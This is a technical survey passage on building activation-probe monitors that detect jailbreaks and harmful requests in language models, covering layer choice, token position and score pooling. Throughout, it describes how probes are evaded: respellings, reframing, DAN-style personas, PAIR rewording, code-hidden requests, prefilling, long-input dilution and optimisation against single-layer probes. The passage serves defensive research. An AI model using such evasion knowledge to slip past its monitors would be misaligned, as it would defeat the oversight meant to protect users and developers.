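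Results differ for models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. *PIShield* found no good layer in an untuned Llama-3.1-8B. Wen and colleagues found that layer 1 of an untuned Qwen3-4B separated attacks perfectly from ordinary questions. The two studies used different models, and their harmless examples differed in difficulty, so it isn't clear how much instruction tuning matters. A developer who tunes a model further should repeat the layer comparison afterwards.

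### Reading several layers at once

Different layers miss different attacks. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a small neural-network probe on the last token's vector at every layer of seven open models. In Qwen3-4B, the probe performed poorly on the input to layer 1, where that vector contains nothing from the rest of the prompt. Detection rose sharply after layer 1.

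They then altered harmful prompts in 16 ways, for example by adding a sentence that presented the content as harmless. In some models, putting such a sentence before the request made the late layers miss the harm, but the early layers still detected it. Putting it after the request mostly affected the middle layers. In Wen and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B, by contrast, leetspeak made the early layer fail but not the late ones. A monitor at a single depth may therefore miss one kind of disguise or the other.

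Liu and colleagues chose a set of complementary layers as follows:

1. Train a probe at every layer and keep the layers whose AUROC exceeds a threshold, in descending order.
2. For each remaining layer l, record the probe's score on each of M kinds of altered prompt. This gives a vector B(l) = (s(l, 1), …, s(l, M)).
3. Start with the best layer. Go down the list and add a layer only if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of every layer already chosen is below a second threshold.
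4. Join the states from the chosen layers into one long vector and train a single classifier on it.

Two layers that tend to succeed and fail on the same alterations have a cosine similarity close to 1, so step 3 removes layers that duplicate each other. Neighbouring layers were usually redundant. The procedure chose layers 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24 and 31 in Qwen3-4B, and layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. Using a less suitable group of layers lowered accuracy only from 0.932 to 0.903, so the exact choice of layers seems to matter little.

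Using several layers helped most against deliberate evasion. An attacker who optimised against a single-layer version succeeded every time, but the version with several layers resisted a substantial share of attacks. Liu and colleagues found that changes that lowered the score at one layer often raised it at another.

Their results on ordinary harmful text are less convincing. They trained on harmful descriptions of explicit images and harmless sentences about home life, which differ in much more than harm. A detector could therefore learn the wrong distinction, and adding layers can't fix that. On a mixed set of tweets and other labelled text, the Qwen3-4B detector reached 84% accuracy, but about 84% of the set was harmful, and the detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged nearly everything. Its AUROC there was 0.60.

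The useful layers may also depend on the language. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song et al., 2026) scaled the attention and feed-forward updates up or down in one layer at a time and counted how many harmful requests the model still handled safely. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 had a strong influence across many of the 18 languages. Layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. The experiment measured each layer's influence on behaviour but did not test how well a probe would work there.

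Li and colleagues used these layers to filter training data that would weaken a model's safety, which is a different task from monitoring. Combining a shared layer with language-specific ones did better than the strongest single-layer method on three of four models and about equally well on the fourth. A comparison of layers for a monitor should therefore include every language the product supports.

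A simpler option is to fix the depths in advance. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which detect sabotage and deception, read six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. This avoids choosing layers based on noisy scores, though some of the six may add little.

A probe that reads several layers has more weights to fit. In Qwen3-4B, the state at one layer contains 2,560 numbers, so the states at seven layers contain 17,920. With only a few hundred labelled attacks, it may be safer to train a separate probe for each layer and average the scores.

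### Residual stream, attention and feed-forward outputs

A probe can read one of the updates, a or m, instead of the full residual-stream vector h. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared the three sources on conversations about biological and chemical weapons, using probes that combined activations from all layers. The paper measured AUROC on a logarithmic false-alarm axis, as Cunningham and colleagues did. The table shows the best source for each model and its lead over the residual stream, in percentage points.

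| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | attention, +1.5 | feed-forward, +12 |
| Qwen3-8B | feed-forward, +3.6 | feed-forward, +6.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | attention, +2.4 | feed-forward, +10.9 |

The residual stream never performed best, but neither alternative was best everywhere. Reading updates directly probably helps in large part because they are easier to learn from. Missing information can't fully explain the residual stream's disadvantage, since a linear probe with access to h at every layer could subtract neighbouring states to obtain a(l, t) + m(l, t), the combined update of each layer. However, the probe could not separate a from m, and it would have to learn the subtraction from limited data, which is harder because the running sum is much larger than the updates. If the advantage does come from easier learning, it may shrink with more training data.

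In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined 18 models before and after they were trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In all 36 versions, attention updates distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better on average than feed-forward updates did, and the gap was widest in early layers. Adding the attention update made the two groups of prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, while adding the feed-forward update made almost no difference.

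Late feed-forward networks instead contributed most to making refusal words more likely than compliant ones. After the additional training, the final quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 64% of the feed-forward contribution to refusing harmful requests, up from 23% before it. The ability to distinguish harmful prompts did not systematically improve.

This is an argument against monitoring only where the model's refusal forms. Some jailbreaks left fairly strong evidence of harm in the attention updates but little sign of refusal later, so a monitor that looks only for refusal would miss them. Weng and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide which reminder, if any, to add to a prompt. Its three error rates averaged 38.1% with the evidence of harm alone, 35.0% with the evidence of refusal alone, and 30.3% with both.

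*AISA* (2026) also found that the outputs of attention heads were the best place to read a safety signal. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) provides only weak evidence against this. Bypassing the most affected layers entirely left 22 of 100 jailbreaks successful, while bypassing only their attention left 39. But removing a whole layer naturally disrupts more than removing part of it, and the experiment measured which parts of the model are necessary to produce the harmful answer, which says little about which vector a probe should read. Since results differ by topic and model, it makes sense to compare all three sources.

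### A procedure for selecting layers

The comparison needs three separate datasets: one to train the probes, one to choose the layers, and one for the final test. It is best to divide attacks by family, so that the layers are chosen using attacks unlike those in training. Dong and colleagues note that a developer can choose the layer without using the final test set.

1. **Sweep all layers.** Train a probe at every layer for the residual stream and, if the software exposes them, the attention and feed-forward outputs. Keep the token position and the training examples fixed.
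2. **Score each layer on several kinds of unfamiliar attack.** Include altered spellings, reframed requests, unseen attack families and all supported languages. The harmless examples should include text that resembles attacks.
3. **Use the weakest result.** For each layer l, set the threshold that gives the permitted false-alarm rate, and measure the recall r(l, k) on each kind of attack k. The layer's score is S(l) = min over k of r(l, k).
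4. **Choose a band.** Find neighbouring layers whose scores are too close to the best to tell apart, and take a layer from inside that band. If no layer does well on every kind of attack, combine layers that fail on different ones.
5. **Test once on the remaining data, and repeat the whole procedure for each model.**

Suppose a developer tests a 36-layer model with 100 attacks of each kind and allows false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. The recall figures here are invented:

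| Layer | Respelled | Reframed | New family | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 36 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Layer 24 has the highest average, but layers 16 and 20 have better worst cases. The standard error of a recall r measured on n attacks is √(r(1−r)/n), which here is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 100), or about 0.035. The test therefore can't distinguish layers 16, 20 and 24, and a small change in the data might move the best score to a neighbouring layer. Layer 20 is a reasonable choice because it is in the middle of this range. Wen and colleagues found that the peak in their flip rates also moved by several layers between prompt templates, and they recommend reporting a window of layers.

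*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured how much choosing the best layer on the final test data inflates accuracy. The inflation was between 0.001 and 0.019 on tasks unrelated to safety, with 12 layers to choose from. If data is too scarce for separate training, validation and test sets, nested cross-validation avoids this bias by repeatedly setting aside one part of the data for testing and choosing the layer on the rest. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) chose the layer for its jailbreak probe by ordinary cross-validation and acknowledges that the selection was not fully nested.

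When a probe fails on altered text, the model itself may be unable to read the text. A developer can check this by asking the model to decode a sample. If it can't, no choice of layer is likely to help, and the attack is unlikely to work on that model either. He et al. encoded harmful requests in ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B had not learned, and their probes scored an AUROC of only about 0.60 despite having access to every layer. After the model was trained to decode the ciphers, the same probes reached up to 0.989 without being retrained. A later version of a model may likewise be able to read a cipher that the current one can't, which is another reason to repeat the sweep after every model update.

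## Choosing the token position for text input

A layer sweep keeps the token position fixed, so the developer has to choose that position separately. In a chat, software wraps every message in a template, which adds a few marker tokens after the user's text to end the user's turn and mark the start of the reply. *COSMIC* (2025) calls these post-instruction tokens. For example, "How are bombs made at home" might be followed by an end-of-turn marker, a label for the assistant and a line break. A monitor that takes a single reading can take it at five kinds of position.

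| Reading position | What the state can contain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| At a harmful word | the text up to that word | the user's purpose may only appear later |
| Last token of the request | the whole request | the score may depend on which token comes last |
| Template tokens after the request | the whole request | the score may follow the model's decision to refuse |
| End of an added suffix | the whole request and the suffix | the result depends on the suffix's wording |
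| First tokens of the reply | the request and the reply so far | the model has already begun to answer |

A harmful word can be anywhere in a prompt, so a monitor that reads at that word has to score every token and pool the scores. The software can find the other four positions in any prompt.

Template tokens have a clear advantage because they are the same in every prompt and start from the same vector, so any difference between prompts at those positions must have come through attention. The last token of the request varies between prompts, which can distort a probe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured harm at that position in models from 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the scores depended largely on which token ended the instruction. A developer who uses the last request token should make sure that harmful and harmless training prompts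 have similar endings, for example that they end with a question mark equally often.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the request. It compares what the model's states represent at the last token of the request and at the last template token, because both can draw on the whole request.

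Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so two clusters of states could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. Exceptions to this pattern help distinguish the two. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the last template token, the states instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. Of the neighbouring positions that Zhao and colleagues checked, only the last token of the request grouped by harmfulness.

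They then tested whether the two kinds of state have different effects. For each position t they computed a direction

v(l, t) = mean of h(l, t) over harmful requests − mean of h(l, t) over harmless requests

and steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its states. The direction from the request's last token is the harmfulness direction, and the one from the template is the refusal direction. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so that result alone couldn't separate them.

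The researchers therefore added a question to the prompt, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The slides by Zhao and colleagues show that adding the refusal direction also changed it to "No".

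Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm. The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the judgment stays the same, because "No" is a typical refusal word. If the refusal direction just makes such words more likely, the model would answer "No" about the cake whatever its judgment of harm. The bomb example fits this explanation, and the researchers also suggest that the direction may elicit refusal words directly.

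Later work on other models also finds little similarity between the two directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, was about 0.1 in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the direction for deciding to respond is nearly perpendicular to the one for judging an input safe. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 recognised harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946, yet running or skipping a single later layer could switch the reply between refusal and compliance.

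A probe at the template tokens may track whether the model will refuse a request rather than whether the request is harmful. Such a probe would give low scores to the harmful requests that the model is about to answer and high scores to those it would have refused anyway. Weng and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

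Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that classifies requests using the harmfulness clusters. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests. This matters to companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals that a template-token probe may depend on.

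Still, clusters show which property dominates a state, and a trained probe can recover others. Wen and colleagues' layer 24 probe read the last prompt token and detected attacks whether or not the model obeyed them. A template token can therefore work if the training data includes enough harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, so that harm and refusal aren't correlated. At the last token of the request, the training data needs to cover every category of harm, because Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories than the refusal direction does.

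### Jailbreaks that hide the harm

Some jailbreaks also weaken the harmfulness signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B along both directions, mainly at layer 27 of 32. They also measured harm during the reply.

| Attack | Harmfulness, end of request | Refusal, template token | Harmfulness, during reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (the model plays a persona) | high | low | high |
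| PAIR (a reworded request) | low | high | high |
| CodeAttack (a request hidden in code) | low | low | moderate |

A monitor that measures harmfulness at the end of the request would catch the persona attack but could miss the other two. A monitor that measures refusal would catch only the reworded requests. The model answered those requests even though the refusal measurement was high, so something besides the refusal direction must also affect whether it answers.

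A low score along one of these directions doesn't mean every probe would fail. Chua and colleagues derived the directions from 300 plainly harmful requests and 300 ordinary chat prompts, with no jailbreaks among them. A probe trained on reworded and encoded requests might detect other evidence of harm at the same position.

The choice of position also depends on the layer. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. In the middle of this model, readings at the two positions probably measure much the same thing, and the distinction that Zhao and colleagues describe matters mainly in later layers.

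### Typing errors near the reading position

A single reading is also sensitive to small changes in the text just before it. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested this on three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families by replacing single letters with ones from neighbouring keys. It measured the angle between the model's states with and without the typo, because the lengths of the states barely changed.

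At the altered token, the state rotated by 43° to 56° on average. Ten tokens later, the shift was less than 15% of that. A large shift is expected at the altered position because it now holds a different token. Later positions still hold their original tokens, so the error affects them only through attention.

What matters to a monitor is how much of the shift reaches the token it reads. The researchers measured this at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the end-of-turn marker. A wrong letter ten tokens earlier turned the state there by 4.7°. Typing a slash instead of the final question mark turned it by 26.4°, while two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6°. For a state of length R and a turn of θ degrees, the score of a linear probe with weights w can change by at most

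|w| · 2R · sin(θ/2),

so the slash allows more than five times the change in score that the earlier wrong letter does.

To test the effect on detection, David and colleagues trained a linear probe at this marker on 29 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test message, such as wrong letters and missing full stops, mostly near the end. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of attacks caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would hardly notice the change. The share caught by a small neural network at the same position fell by 12.5 points, about as much as for the linear probe, which suggests that the problem was the position and that a more powerful classifier wouldn't help.

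The errors rarely changed how the model itself interpreted a prompt. A second language model compared the first model's replies to the original prompts with its replies to the altered ones, some of which had far heavier errors, and judged that the interpreted intent was the same in 94.6% of cases.

Retraining the probe on messages with random combinations of similar errors helped, but its detection rate on altered attacks was 93.8%, still 3.7 percentage points lower than on unaltered ones. This remedy requires anticipating the errors that users and attackers will make. Pooling over many tokens almost eliminated the loss from errors near the end, though some pooling rules did badly when errors affected every second word.

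### Reading after an added suffix

If the effect of an error fades within a few tokens, the monitor can read a few tokens later. The user's message has ended by then, so David and colleagues append about 30 tokens of their own. Their suffix is a general instruction to reflect on the message and answer completely, and contains nothing about harm. For a request that ends at position T and a suffix of S tokens, the procedure is as follows:

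1. Run the request through the model as usual and store the keys and values of every layer for positions 1 to T.
2. Start a separate branch from this store.
3. Run the suffix on the branch. Its tokens attend to the stored keys and values of the request and to earlier suffix tokens.
4. Apply the probe to h(l, T+S), the state at the suffix's last token.
5. Discard the suffix's keys and values, and generate the reply from the original store.

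The suffix doesn't change the reply. It comes after position T, so the causal mask prevents it from changing anything in the original store, and the model never attends to it while writing the reply. If the suffix were left in place, every word of the reply could attend to it.

When the researchers added the typing errors, a probe trained and read at the end of the suffix caught 98.7% of attacks, down from 99.3%. The suffix cut the loss by 95%, from 12.0 percentage points to 0.6. The end of the suffix also worked better than the original position on unaltered text.

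Putting the suffix in a separate system message after the user's turn left roughly half as much of the shift as putting it inside the user's message. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and between 71 and 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't* points out that several probes can also share one stored request, each with its own suffix.

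These figures come from one model, and from test messages drawn from the same datasets as the training data. When David and colleagues tested on datasets absent from training, the probe caught only 38.9% of attacks without the suffix and 47.2% with it. Typing errors lowered those rates by 3.5 and 4.5 points, respectively. The suffix still improved detection on the new datasets, but it no longer protected against typing errors.

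### What the suffix should ask

A suffix can also be a question to the model, as in the Anthropic design, which appends one about harm before the probe reads the activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested which part of such a question helps. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, with 13 public benchmarks, nine of which contained attacks. They always tested the probe on a benchmark it had not been trained on.

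The suffixes had similar lengths and the same opening words. One told the model to read the message carefully. Another told it to classify the message as A or B, without saying what the letters meant. A third named the real classes, malicious and benign. The table gives the average change compared with no suffix, in percentage points, with AUROC scaled to 100.

| Measure and suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
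|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC: read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| AUROC: A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| AUROC: malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Attacks caught at 1% false alarms: read carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Attacks caught at 1% false alarms: A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Attacks caught at 1% false alarms: malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

The meaningless question did about as well as the real one by AUROC, and David and Fomin conclude that the format of a classification task improves the ranking. The results for Gemma suggest a possible explanation. Without a suffix, the directions that separated attacks from harmless text in different datasets were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. With a classification suffix, the similarity rose to 0.90, so what a probe learned from one dataset applied to the others.

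However, not every question improves the AUROC. Asking Llama to classify the message by grammar raised it by 2.0 points, while asking for a classification by length lowered it by 1.6.

At the strict threshold a monitor would use, the wording matters more. Replacing A and B with the real classes added 28 points on Llama, 6.6 on Gemma and almost nothing on Qwen. On Llama, the meaningless question made detection worse than no suffix, so the whole improvement came from naming the real criterion. On Gemma, most of the improvement came with any instruction, even one to read carefully.

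Naming the real classes is the better default, but the detector is still weak. With the classes named, the probe caught an average of about 51% of attacks on Llama, 42% on Gemma and 35% on Qwen across the nine benchmarks. Results on individual benchmarks can be much worse than these averages. On one collection of prompt injections, naming the classes reduced the share that the Qwen probe caught from 14.9% to 0.5%.

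David and Fomin recommend a broad criterion because preliminary tests suggest that wording tailored to one benchmark transfers poorly to other kinds of input. They tested only chat-style messages, so the results may not hold for long documents or tool outputs. An attacker who knows about the suffix could write a request that tells the model how to answer the question, and the benchmarks don't include such attacks.

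### Reading the first tokens of the reply

A monitor that reads only the input can block a request before the user sees any answer. Reading the reply takes longer, but can reveal harm that the input states didn't show clearly. When Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness over the first 32 tokens of the reply, replies to persona attacks and reworded requests looked like ordinary harmful replies. Replies to requests hidden in code gave a weaker signal, but were still distinct from harmless replies.

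By then the model has written part of its answer. The refusal signal also returned during successful jailbreaks, but too late to stop the model from complying. A separate monitor can still stop the text, as OpenAI's system does when it pauses a reply for a second check. For chat, it therefore makes sense to take one reading before the reply, to stop recognisable requests, and another during it, to catch requests whose harm becomes clear only in the answer. An agent may do damage with its first tool call, so its monitor should also read the last token before each action.

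Checking for a loss of refusal at the first generated token can be misleading. *First Token Matters* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one of these models, the refusal signal dropped around the first generated token for both harmless and harmful requests, so a monitor that treated this drop as a warning would raise false alarms.

A probe that reads a short window can also pick up the style of the opening instead of the request. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) used a probe to detect prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. The probe read the average state over the first five generated tokens, which in these attacks were typically a phrase of compliance such as "Sure, here's how to". Mitra found signs that on several models the probe responded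 to such phrases and not to the harmful request.

In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so neither the detection rates nor the measurements behind the diagnosis can be used. But the weakness is visible in the design. One training set contained 600 harmful requests with a prefilled opening and only 15 harmless ones. In one evaluation, replies were labelled as harmful based on only their first five tokens, so a reply that opened with a compliant phrase could be labelled harmful before any harmful content appeared.

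"Sure, here's how to" can introduce a cake recipe or instructions for a bomb. The activations at those tokens can also carry information about the request, but if the phrase appears almost only in harmful training examples, a probe can learn to predict the labels from the phrase alone. It may then flag the recipe and miss bomb instructions that begin in a neutral tone.

The training data should therefore include harmful and harmless replies that open the same way, each labeled based on the full reply. Chua and colleagues came close to this by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones in which the model also complied. But better training data can't help if the harm begins after the window ends. An attacker can ask for a long, harmless introduction first, so the monitor has to keep checking the reply as it grows.

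## Combining scores across tokens in long inputs

A monitor that scores every token can be used without knowing in advance where harmful content will appear, but its scores still have to be combined. For an input of 100,000 tokens, the monitor must use 100,000 scores to make one decision, which is whether to let the input through, block it or send it on for a second check. The pooling rule that combines the scores can miss a short harmful passage even when the probe scores every token of it correctly. It can also flag a harmless document because of one odd score.

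### Pooling rules and dilution

Here s_t is the probe's score at position t, before conversion to a probability, and T is the number of tokens. The table lists the common pooling rules and the result of each on an input in which 50 consecutive tokens in the middle score 4 and all others score 0.

| Pooling rule | Score of the whole input | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/T) Σ_t s_t | 0.2 | 0.002 |
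| Last token | s_T | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | max_t s_t | 4 | 4 |
| Exponential moving average | max_t e_t, where e_t = α s_t + (1 − α) e_(t−1) and e_0 = 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Rolling mean | max_t (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−M+1)) / M | 4 | 4 |
| Attention-weighted | Σ_t a_t s_t, where a_t = exp(u_t) / Σ_k exp(u_k) | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| Rolling attention | the highest attention-weighted mean in any window of M tokens | 4 | 4 |

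The moving average here uses α = 0.5, and the windows have M = 10 tokens. In attention-weighted pooling, the probe learns a second direction q, and u_t = q · h(l, t) determines how much token t counts. The example assumes that u_t is 3 higher at the harmful tokens than at the others.

With mean pooling, the harmful tokens add only 50 × 4 / 100,000 tokens = 0.002 to the input's score. The mean scores of harmless inputs usually differ by far more than that, so no useful threshold could separate this input from them.

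With attention weighting, the problem still appears, but only in longer inputs. Each harmful token counts about 20 times as much as a harmless one (e³ ≈ 20), so the passage gets half the total weight among 1,000 tokens but only 1% among 100,000. For the passage to keep half the weight in the longer input, the gap in u_t would have to grow from about 3 to 7.6. Training a probe only on short inputs does not push it to learn such a large gap.

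The last token scores 0 in this example, but in a real model attention may carry the content to that token, and adding a suffix to the input can make this more likely.

### What the maximum costs

Taking the maximum restores the full score of 4 at any length, but it gives every harmless token a chance to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has a probability q of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the probability of a false alarm on the whole input is

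1 − (1 − q)^T.

If each token in a harmless input has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance that at least one crosses it is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens, 9.5% for 100,000 and 59% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real false alarm rate grows more slowly, but a threshold that works on short inputs can still be much too low for long ones.

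Averaging over a window before taking the maximum removes much of this noise. Suppose harmless scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. About 2,300 of 100,000 tokens will exceed a threshold of 2. The mean of 16 such scores has a standard deviation of 1/√16 = 0.25, so the threshold is eight standard deviations away and practically no window will reach it. The harmful passage still scores 4. Averaging helps less in real text, where scores aren't always independent, because a harmless paragraph about explosives can raise all its scores together. A window much longer than the passage also dilutes the harmful score, and a 200-token window would reduce it from 4 to 1.

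An exponential moving average has a similar effect but stores only one number between tokens. With α = 0.5, the last four tokens have 94% of the weight, so the rule behaves much like a maximum. A lone token scoring 4 raises the average to 2. With α = 0.1, the lone token raises it only to 0.4, while the 50-token passage raises it to 3.98.

### Probes trained on short inputs and used on long ones

Changing the pooling rule can improve a monitor even when the training stays the same. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison of low-compute monitors, Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on the mean state of each prompt, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about bioweapons. The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of them written by people who had succeeded in getting a harmful response from a model. They measured performance by AUROC with a logarithmic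 false-alarm axis.

With mean pooling, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the comparison, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. With a moving average at α = 0.5, it did better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model and worse than one that used 9%. A probe at the end of a suffix did about as well as the moving-average probe. None of the attackers had targeted these probes, so the ranking might change under direct attack.

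In the Gemini study of January 2026, Kramár and colleagues tested much longer inputs. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using about 3,200 examples with attacks of under 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, they combined requests with public code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

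Most of the probes first passed each state through a small neural network. Some then used several heads, each with its own learned weights, and added up the results. MultiMax took each head's maximum score across tokens. Another design applied attention weighting within 10-token windows and took the highest result. The researchers also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a form of MultiMax on its own.

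| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted in training, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax in training and use, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Final AlphaEvolve design | 4.8% | 1.7% |
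| Attention-weighted probe, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Mean and attention-weighted pooling missed most long attacks, as expected from the dilution example. Replacing attention weighting with maxima after training eliminated missed attacks but caused false alarms on 44% of harmless inputs. The threshold probably made the false alarms worse. Kramár and colleagues chose it to minimise a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks, but they used only short inputs, on which a rule whose false-alarm rate rises with length can look safe.

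Rolling attention avoided both failures, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further experiments. But its lead over other good designs is uncertain, because it beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time when they resampled their training runs. Even with better pooling, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories.

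Training the attention-weighted probe on long inputs also worked, but it raised training costs 22-fold. Long inputs are difficult to train on because they need so much memory. In a model as wide as Llama-3.3-70B, one layer's states for a million tokens take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The full set of long inputs didn't fit into the memory of Google's AI chips, so the software had to keep loading and unloading data during training. Rolling attention reached a similar overall error after training on short inputs alone.

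### When the evidence runs through the whole conversation

Mean pooling is sometimes a reasonable choice. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where the outcome could seriously affect people. They trained on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested on about 6,500 conversations from six other datasets, none longer than 4,000 tokens.

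Attention weighting, softmax pooling and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. The attention-weighted probe's average AUROC on the test data was 0.916. Softmax pooling weights each token by its own score instead of by a separately learned weight. Using only the last token did consistently poorly. The maximum and a rolling mean over 40 tokens came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues.

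This ranking is almost the reverse of the Gemini results, but two differences between the tasks explain much of this. The inputs were short, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on context from the entire conversation, which a maximum ignores because it keeps only the score of the most alarming word.

Harmless text could still hide a short harmful request from the attention-weighted probe. The probe's score fell when a prompt asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street, even though such a prompt needs only a few dozen tokens.

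### Training for sustained evidence

A probe that scores each token needs a label for each token, but datasets usually label only whole conversations. If a harmful conversation opens with 500 harmless tokens, ordinary training pushes the probe to score those tokens as harmful too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this through the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The probe first averages its scores over the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z_t. The loss is then

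L = Σ_t ω_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with ω_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where y is the label of the whole exchange, σ converts the score to a probability, and BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. A position that scores 3 has about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the harmless opening low at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, training concentrates on the highest scores, which are the ones that would cause false alarms.

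Anthropic trained this probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, joining the states from all layers. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats from a public collection, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time. That almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using fewer layers made the probe worse, as did removing the smoothing or the weighting.

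In April 2026, He and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of false alarm by training the probe on several windows at once. For each example, they averaged the K highest smoothed scores:

z_seq = (1/K) Σ z_t over the K highest-scoring windows,

with 16-token windows and K = 8. For harmless examples, they added a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows varied widely. Applying the penalty to harmful examples as well generally made detection worse, because real evidence can be spread unevenly over a conversation.

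On biology conversations, Llama-3.1-8B probes trained with the *Constitutional Classifiers++* loss had an AUROC of 65.4 (scaled to 100, with a logarithmic false-alarm axis). The eight-window rule raised this to 78.8, and adding the penalty raised it to 82.2. The share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate was about 36% higher than with strong earlier probes. Averaging over eight windows worked better than averaging over four or 16.

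He and colleagues attribute the improvement to requiring several windows to support a decision. But their formula lets the windows overlap, so one token with an extreme score raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it, enough to fill all eight places. In operation, the probe uses a moving average, so the eight-window rule affects only training. The improvement is real, but it may come from how the rule shapes the learned weights rather than from a strict requirement for evidence in several places.

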